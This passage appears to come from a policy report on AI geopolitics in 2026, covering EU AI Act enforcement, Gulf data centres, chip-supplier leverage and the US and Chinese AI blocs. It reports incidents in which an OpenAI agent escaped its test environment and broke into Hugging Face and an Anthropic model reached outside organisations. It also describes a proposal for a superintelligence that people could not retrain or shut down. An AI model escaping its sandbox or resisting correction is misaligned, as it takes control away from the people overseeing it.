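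The signatures are only modest evidence that the EU has changed how companies build models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. However, the developer does the assessment itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

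### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some leading developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

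In accidents over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

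Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these accidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could answer that the duty to manage systemic risk begins before release, as the duty to notify the Commission does. If the exemption applies, the Act does little to regulate the stage at which the most dangerous events in AI scenarios usually happen.

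The Commission's language has been stronger than its actions. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December it had announced no fine, restriction or recall involving a general-purpose model under the Act. The Commission had said in advance, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that talks with developers would remain its first choice, so four months without a penalty is not surprising.

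The AI Office is also small for the job. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Chinese developers have had even less public contact with the Act. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said the first questions went to makers of the most advanced models worldwide, but has not named the companies. The best-known European action against a Chinese developer came under the GDPR. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models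 and run them on their own computers, so a recall of such a model would be hard to enforce.

### Models that reach Europe late

Companies have sometimes kept models out of Europe and blamed its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Anthropic's Mythos took longer to reach Europe for other reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of mainly American companies a preview of the model so that they could fix software flaws before hackers found them. The Commission then sought access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

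Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the US export order of June interrupted it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview while ENISA lost it. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after the preview came out.

ENISA began testing less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand access to models. The new power may have helped, but Washington had also lifted its controls on 30 June, so it's unclear from the dates alone which mattered more. Anthropic's caution caused the first delay and the US government caused the second, so neither resulted from the AI Act.

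The Mythos case also weakens the threat of a recall. Regnier spoke of recalling models one day after the news that ENISA had finally obtained one. A government that has spent months asking for a product will find it hard to ban, and the developer knows this. The threat would be more credible if Europeans had a good substitute, which is one argument for the plans to build joint European models. *Europe 2031* describes a future in which Washington rations Europe's access to compute. A ban would achieve little in that situation, because Europeans would be the ones asking for more.

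### American pressure

The US government objected to the rules for general-purpose models well before the Commission could enforce them. When the EU confirmed the Code in August 2025, American officials accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Later that month President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the US Trade Representative named European firms, including Mistral AI, that could face fees or restrictions in return. The threat to limit chip exports is the most serious for AI, because European data centres depend on American chips.

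This pressure may not explain the Digital Omnibus, because many European companies also wanted a delay and the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. If Washington's main aim was to protect American model makers, it got little from the package, since the Commission's powers over them began on schedule.

Pressure may still explain why the Commission has used those powers so gently, though a new and understaffed office might have been as gentle without it. In December 2025 the Commission did fine Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and Washington responded with visa bans on a former commissioner and four other people. The Commission opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexual images made with the Grok chatbot. So the Commission will sometimes penalise an American technology company despite threats, but a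 large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much harder test of that willingness.

The pressure may also ease. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

### Have other countries copied the EU?

The best evidence on copying is the study by Schwab and colleagues of twenty AI middle powers, which include the EU, Japan, India, Britain, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official laws, guidance and strategies for provisions specific to general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess systemic risk, ways to test models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and ways to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. They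 excluded court rulings, voluntary industry commitments and anything related to defence.

| What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with some provision in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22 percent |
| Binding instruments that don't define general-purpose AI | About three-quarters |
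| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to evaluate models | None |

Other governments use much of the EU's vocabulary but have not adopted its central duty. They mostly regulate the companies that use AI, through institutions that already supervised them for other reasons. Their prohibitions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. In most of these countries, a bank or an online platform might break the law by misusing a model, but the model's developer would have no duty to test it first.

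The counts may even overstate the EU's influence, because the sample includes France and Germany, where the AI Act already applies. That leaves 17 jurisdictions that could have copied it. The study also wasn't designed to trace where each rule came from. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions belong to a group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced principles for advanced AI in 2023, so some of the shared language may have come from there.

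The study may have come too early to settle the question. Kenya and Nigeria have yet to finish their rules, and other countries may want to see how the Act works before they copy it. South Korea already has a partly similar law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks, but does not specifically require them to evaluate the models.

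California matters more to frontier developers than most of the countries in the sample because several developers are based there. The state's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic risks and serious incidents, but it defines the harms differently from EU law. It is therefore hard to tell whether an American developer that publishes a safety plan does so because of EU or California law.

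### If the model never reaches the market

In a fast scenario, a company may put its most capable models to work internally before selling them, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. According to an explanatory passage in the AI Act, its duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model which trains OpenBrain's commercial products is essential to them. OpenBrain would disagree, and a court might take years to decide.

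Enforcement is slow even without a court case. The Commission sent its first questions in August 2026 and was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details in late November. In *AI 2027*, the committee makes its decision about Agent-4 only two months after the White House gives its allies limited access to Agent-3.

CMS was unsure whether the Act covered Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the EU market. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that Regnier relied on the Code instead, saying it required Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That requirement depends on a voluntary commitment by Anthropic, which Meta and the Chinese developers have not made. A government order would put a model further beyond the reach of EU rules. If a government took over a frontier project for military use,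 the Act wouldn't apply, because it excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

Defenders of EU influence reply that companies use revenue from deployed models to develop the next generation. A company that keeps its best model for internal use still needs customers for its other models, and many of those customers are European. The Commission could threaten that income even if it never saw the internal model.

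The faster a developer is growing, the less time it would lose by losing the European market. Suppose that a company's compute is proportional to its revenue and triples every year, and that Europe provides a fifth of the revenue. Losing Europe would leave it with 80 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and it would take about two and a half months to make up the difference. If its compute grew tenfold every year, the delay would be about five weeks.

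Two and a half months could still matter, since DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. But an EU ban on one American company would help its Chinese rival, so Washington would have a strong reason to stop the ban or compensate the company. A rule that applied to all developers would disturb the race less, though it would cost the most for those with the most European customers. The loss also takes time to have an effect, because a developer has usually already paid for this year's data centres.

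A government that withholds models also has to replace the income their developers lose. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, it warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Washington could sustain such a halt for long only by funding the laboratories itself or persuading investors to wait. If it did, Europe would have no sales to restrict and could influence frontier developers only through what they need to buy, such as chips made with ASML's machines.

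## Do Gulf data centres and chip suppliers give their owners leverage?

The Gulf states offer frontier developers sites for data centres and money to build them, while the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply chips, their parts or the machines that make them. A country's leverage depends on how much a developer would lose if the country refused to deal with it, and on how soon the developer could find a replacement. The chip suppliers have more leverage than the Gulf states because a developer would lose more without them and take longer to replace them, although the Gulf projects are much more visible.

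### What the Gulf states are building

The largest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The presidents of both countries attended its launch in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, about the output of five nuclear power plants. At full capacity it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

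The project is led by G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is a fifth of the first phase and 4 percent of the whole campus.

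Saudi Arabia's project is less advanced. The country's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 (Hancock 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). In early 2026, all data centres in the country, including those not used for AI, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts.

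Humain's recent deals are much smaller than its targets. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that this means about 27,000 chips. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain was still looking for a contractor that month to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh.

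Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the smaller loan buys chips for 25 megawatts of capacity, while the larger pays for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt, forty times as much. It interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. It also notes that the state oil company, Aramco, owns 49 percent of Humain.

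### Chips on American terms

Both projects run on American chips, and Washington decides who may have them. In the 2025 deal, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. In return, it got access to Nvidia's chips.

The US Commerce Department eased the terms in July 2026 by moving the UAE into a favoured group for exports. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reports that the group includes NATO countries and other allies, and that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for US security interests, including during the American campaign against Iran, and says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise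 to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States.

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the Emirati government, but not state-owned companies, receive AI chips without a licence. It gives the same right to eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. G42 and a related company, Core42, also have it, but only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become US companies by then, they must apply again.

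Executives at G42, the UAE's leading AI company, have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, Hancock reports. The UAE evidently had some leverage, since it got terms that Saudi Arabia and Israel did not. But it is not an independent centre of power if G42 may have to come under American ownership to keep its chips.

Another US rule, from November 2026, makes it harder for Gulf states to find customers elsewhere. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

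### Speed and war

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that speed matters more to the Gulf's appeal than cheap energy and low taxes, the reasons people often give. The three Carnegie researchers estimated the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries, taking into account construction, equipment, running costs, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to start operating. They put the value at about $10 billion in the United States and calculated how much various changes would reduce it.

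| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a data centre of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity usually costs less than a tenth of that. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the construction bill and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour do little to reduce it.

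The UAE comes first in the ranking and the United States second. A typical Emirati project takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, partly because Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI projects.

The UAE's margin over the United States is only 3.5 percent, or about $350 million on a $10 billion data centre. That is roughly the most the UAE could demand, in taxes or other concessions, before a developer would do better in Texas. If American projects were delayed by a year, the UAE's margin over them would grow, but Finland, India and Canada would also overtake the United States, so developers could build there instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train frontier models, and a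 country with several gigawatts ready at once might be harder to replace.

Their main ranking leaves out the war that began in February 2026 with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that houses American troops and that Iran has targeted during the war.

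The UAE is now revising its plans, according to The Straits Times. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection, but the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, underground buildings, and halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how a war would affect an Emirati project. A short war delays it by six months and a longer one by a year, with higher building and insurance costs in both cases.

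| Scenario | Value of a UAE data centre compared with a US one |
|---|---|
| No war | 3.5 percent higher |
| Short war | 1.7 percent lower |
| Long war | 7.8 percent lower |

In a long war the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. The war also makes the Gulf states more dependent on the United States, which supplies much of their air defence. Iran's attacks show that a state without frontier AI can disable other countries' data centres, as deterrence by sabotage assumes, but they hit ordinary cloud facilities rather than a superintelligence project.

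### Who can switch the chips off

Several parties could stop a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Washington can block exports of new chips and order American companies to stop serving customers there. It probably can't turn off chips already installed, since Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. OpenAI can withdraw its models. The Emirati government can cut the electricity or seize the building, and Iran can bomb it.

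The Emirati government would find its leverage awkward to use. If it seized the chips, they would keep working, but it would need models to run on them. Washington would be unlikely to send more chips, and without them the data centre would soon fall behind. Cutting off the electricity could stop the government's own AI services as well as OpenAI's, depending on which halls lost supply.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that hosts could still gain something like the power of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could cause real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. But a fast-growing developer would recover from losing its Gulf sites even sooner than from losing its European customers. If it had 5 percent of its compute in the Gulf and its total compute tripled every year, it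 would replace the lost compute in about two and a half weeks. The Gulf's data centres also need American permission for their chips, whereas oil producers own their oil and can sell it to anyone.

The threat would be more serious if a company depended on one site for a particular training run, or if several host countries acted together. It would also be more serious for the Gulf's neighbours, which may come to rely on those data centres and have no alternative.

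### Gulf money in American AI

The Gulf states have also invested heavily in the companies that build frontier AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the first four backers of Stargate in the United States and has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain has invested in xAI.

An AI fund run by MGX has raised $49 billion, and the company is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to the Carnegie researchers' figures. The whole fund would cover less than four weeks of that spending.

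These minority stakes don't let the investors decide what the companies build or who may use it, but they may still give them some influence. In a 2025 memo published by *Wired*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of further Gulf investment would make it harder for the company to refuse investors' requests. Such influence is greatest when a company is short of money, and it shrinks if other investors are willing to replace those from the Gulf.

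Hancock reports that Humain says it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. This condition could bring business to Saudi Arabia, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best models if the US government objects.

The UAE also has a stake in chipmaking through its state investor Mubadala, which backs the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* that the company will run two plants under a $21 billion US–Japanese deal and that the US government is taking a further 4 percent stake in it. GlobalFoundries doesn't make the most advanced chips, so the investment gives the UAE no leverage over frontier AI.

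### What the chip suppliers provide

Making a leading AI chip usually involves several countries. An American company such as Nvidia designs it, TSMC makes it in Taiwan using Dutch and Japanese machines, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that goes beside it. The replacement times below are rough estimates based on how long similar projects have taken.

| Supplier | What it provides | How long replacement might take |
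|---|---|---|
| ASML, the Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | A decade or more from scratch. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006, and mass production with EUV began in 2019 |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Manufacturing of most advanced AI chips, and the packaging that joins them to memory | Four to five years for a new factory, and longer to match TSMC's volume. Samsung and Intel could make some chips sooner |
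| SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Two to four years for new factories. The American company Micron already makes a smaller amount |
| Tokyo Electron, Lasertec and others, Japan | Machines that coat and inspect, and many of the specialised chemicals and materials | A year or so to approve a different chemical, and several years for some machines |

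China has been trying to replace ASML for years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made working chips. The United States can already buy ASML's machines but lacks enough factories to use them. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024.

How quickly a refusal to supply took effect would depend on the supplier. A halt in TSMC's shipments would affect developers as soon as stocks ran out. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing chip factories could keep running but couldn't expand as planned, and their machines would eventually need parts and servicing.

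Cutting off the supply of new chips could do far more harm than anything the Gulf states could do. If the same developer, whose compute triples every year, received no new chips for a year, it would end the year with a third of the compute it had expected. If it instead lost the 5 percent of its compute that is in the Gulf, it would still have 95 percent.

### Measuring power by who is needed

The Shapley value is one way to compare these kinds of power. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and political scientists use a version of it to measure voting power. In the calculation, actors join a group one at a time, in random order, and the decisive actor is the one whose arrival gives the group what it needs to win. An actor's value is the share of all possible orders in which it is decisive.

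For actor *i* in a game with *n* actors, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every losing group that *i* would turn into a winning one, and *s* is the number of actors already in that group.

*AI 2027* gives the United States 70 percent of the world's compute, China 10 percent and everyone else 20 percent. If winning takes a majority, the United States has enough by itself and gets the credit in all six orders. Its value is therefore 1, while China and everyone else each have a value of 0, even though everyone else has twice as much compute as China.

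Now suppose that winning means building frontier AI, and that this takes both American developers and a bloc of chip suppliers. Whichever of the two joins second completes the group, so each has a value of one half. China's value is zero because its joining never completes the group.

The suppliers have even more leverage if they could work equally well with China, because a winning group would then need the suppliers and at least one of the two great powers.

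| Order of joining | Who completes the winning group |
|---|---|
| Suppliers, United States, China | United States |
| Suppliers, China, United States | China |
| United States, suppliers, China | Suppliers |
| United States, China, suppliers | Suppliers |
| China, suppliers, United States | Suppliers |
| China, United States, suppliers | Suppliers |

The suppliers complete the winning coalition in four of the six orders in which the three players can join, so they hold two thirds of the power, and the United States and China hold one sixth each. If the United States can replace the suppliers and win alone, their share falls to one sixth, and they keep that much only because China still needs them. If they can't work with China either, they have no power. The suppliers' share can therefore vary from zero to two thirds while ownership of the world's compute stays the same.

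The same method shows why hosts are weaker. If the United States needed one foreign site and could choose among the UAE, Canada, Finland and India, its value would be four fifths and each host's would be one twentieth. If it could build everything at home, each host's value would be zero.

### What the calculation leaves out

The Shapley value measures how much each party is needed, but not how the others might respond. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order less than two months after issuing it. The United States could retaliate more severely, because ASML's machines depend on American parts, including a light source from its San Diego subsidiary, and TSMC's factories use American as well as Dutch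 equipment.

Security matters even more. The two-thirds result assumes the suppliers would work with China as willingly as with the United States, but Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. A threat to supply China instead would be hard to believe, particularly from Taiwan. One half is therefore a better starting point than two thirds, and even that assumes the suppliers could bear the consequences of refusing the United States.

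The example also treats four countries and many companies as a single bloc. Whether acting separately weakens them depends on whether one can replace another. If the United States needs both Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan each have a value of one third, so the two suppliers together hold two thirds, more than they would as a bloc. If it needs only one of two competing memory makers, the United States has two thirds and each memory maker one sixth. Washington therefore gains from having a second supplier of the same product, and a single country can block production only if nobody else can supply what it does.

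Finally, the suppliers' leverage changes over time. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, much of it in chipmaking. The deal may win goodwill, but each new American factory makes Taiwan easier to replace. If replacing the suppliers takes five years, they keep their full leverage throughout a two-year race but lose it early in a rivalry that lasts for decades, though ASML should keep its leverage longest.

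### Chips for frontier access

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has proposed that the suppliers use this power. He expects US companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become overwhelmingly rich and strong as a result, but he thinks it will need help to stay ahead of China until then. He therefore argues that democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries, should offer to keep supplying the United States with chips if it keeps giving them frontier AI. He says they should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

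The suppliers need a credible alternative in case Washington refuses the trade. Davidson thinks their only one is China, and that they would ultimately have to threaten to sell their chips and machines there instead. He suggests they strengthen their position by hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, using AI widely enough that a cut-off would hurt the companies that sell it, and buying large stakes in those companies. He doesn't recommend that they build their own frontier AI, because they would be unlikely to catch up.

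The UAE has already tried most of Davidson's plan. It hosts OpenAI's partners, invests in AI companies and supports American foreign policy, and it got better access to chips. But to get that access it gave up its ties with China, and the plan depends on having China as an alternative. Hosting also would not have protected the UAE from the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which made no exception for allies.

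Davidson admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments would now consider. It could also backfire. Washington might treat it as a betrayal, speed up its own chipmaking and withdraw military protection, and China, which wants to replace foreign suppliers, might drop them once it could. The threat is most believable from the Netherlands, which is far from China and has the product that is hardest to copy, ASML's machines. But those machines contain American parts, which give Washington a way to object.

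Another weakness is that the United States could break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed its partners. Davidson proposes giving the suppliers a way to destroy American data centres if they lose access. He takes this idea from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A has a similar safeguard. The United States would have to agree to Davidson's proposal while it was still the stronger side, and the suppliers would have to be willing to attack a nuclear-armed ally.

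As a fallback, Davidson wants the suppliers to demand that any superintelligence refuse to help one country crush another. For this to bind the United States, Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, replace it or shut it down. That means permanently handing political and military power to an AI, which Davidson concedes might seem insane. The arrangement would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to regain control.

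Suppliers can ask for something in return for chips without threatening to change sides, and this more modest part of the proposal is also the more useful. They could ask for written guarantees of access, advance notice of any restriction, or enough compute on their own territory to keep essential services running. Washington might accept such terms because refusing would slow the supply of chips and give its allies a reason to look for other arrangements.

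### Poles, partners and hosts

Saudi Arabia has large plans for data centres and is building the power supply for them, but most of the planned compute doesn't exist yet, and the chips need American approval.

The UAE has some bargaining power as a host. It got better terms than its neighbours because of its money, speed and military ties, but it can't easily turn to China, and developers can build elsewhere at a modest cost. Its position would improve if power shortages blocked new data centres in most other countries, or if China had enough good chips to export. It would get worse if the war continued.

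The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are partners with considerable bargaining power, because the United States needs what they make and could not replace all of it within a few years, however much it spent. None of them is a pole, because their security ties and their need for American technology limit how far they can act against Washington. Taiwan comes closest in one respect, since both great powers plan around it, but they plan mostly for what might happen to Taiwan and much less for what its government might choose. The Netherlands has more freedom to choose, and ASML's lead gives it the longest time to use that freedom.

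## Can India and non-aligned states stay outside two blocs?

Many states make no advanced chips and host few data centres, but have minerals, cheap electricity or millions of users that both leading powers want. In 2026 these states had two groupings to choose from, one led by the United States and the other by China. Each grouping has a list of members, but the two are not yet the tight, hostile camps that Wayman described.

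### Washington's grouping

The United States launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February. Ten more joined at a summit in June, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 24 after the summit, and ITIF gives 25 by August. Taiwan has not signed, but it endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

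The declaration is not binding, and the direct benefits of signing it have been small. In March the State Department said it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, which is what the largest American technology companies spend on compute in a little over three hours. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the department had spent. Washington has also offered partners faster customs clearance for AI equipment, starting with a pilot in Panama worth up to $50 million. Access to American chips and models would be worth far more. The declaration promises this to "trusted partners", but the EU's membership of Pax Silica did not get Europe early access to Mythos.

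At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed an AI Opportunity Statement. Its signatories prefer pro-growth policies to strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more demanding but has only ten signatories: the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes materials, software and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems. They also called for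 stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets, and proposed five working groups. The text doesn't name China, although it refers to economic coercion and "non-market" practices, which are common American complaints about China.

The declaration leaves enforcement to each country's own policies, so India can still decide for itself which foreign companies are a threat. Beijing still saw the declaration as an attempt to exclude China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and warns that their own companies will lose markets as a result.

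### Beijing's grouping

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July. By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

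| Document | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7, then 25 by August 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Growth before strict regulation; wider access to AI |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 29, then 38 by November | A permanent organisation for AI cooperation and governance |
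| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters. It is not part of the UN, though *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. In August its members were still settling who would lead it and how. According to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), China's legislature ratified the agreement only in November, and the Foreign Ministry presented the ratification as China taking the lead.

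Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. China also promised the world powerful open-source models. These models could be worth much more to a poor country than the courses, but a country can download them without joining WAICO.

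### Washington's demand to choose

When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate others, according to LatestLY. By August 2026, the department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to pick a side, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). The draft warned that any country that also joined China's framework would lose its place in the American coalition. At the time, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

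It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but it later took the same position in public. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes the department as saying that no country can be a trusted partner "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". The word "substantively" may allow a country to belong to WAICO if it does little there. While WAICO is still being set up, every member can plausibly claim to be doing little.

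The Chinese government has made no matching demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that the two governments' messages differ mainly because the United States already has a strong network of allies, while China has to win over third countries to build an alternative. Chan thinks this gives "swing countries" power.

### What Kazakhstan gained from each side

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, large deposits of critical minerals and cheap electricity. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, joined Pax Silica in Washington in June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

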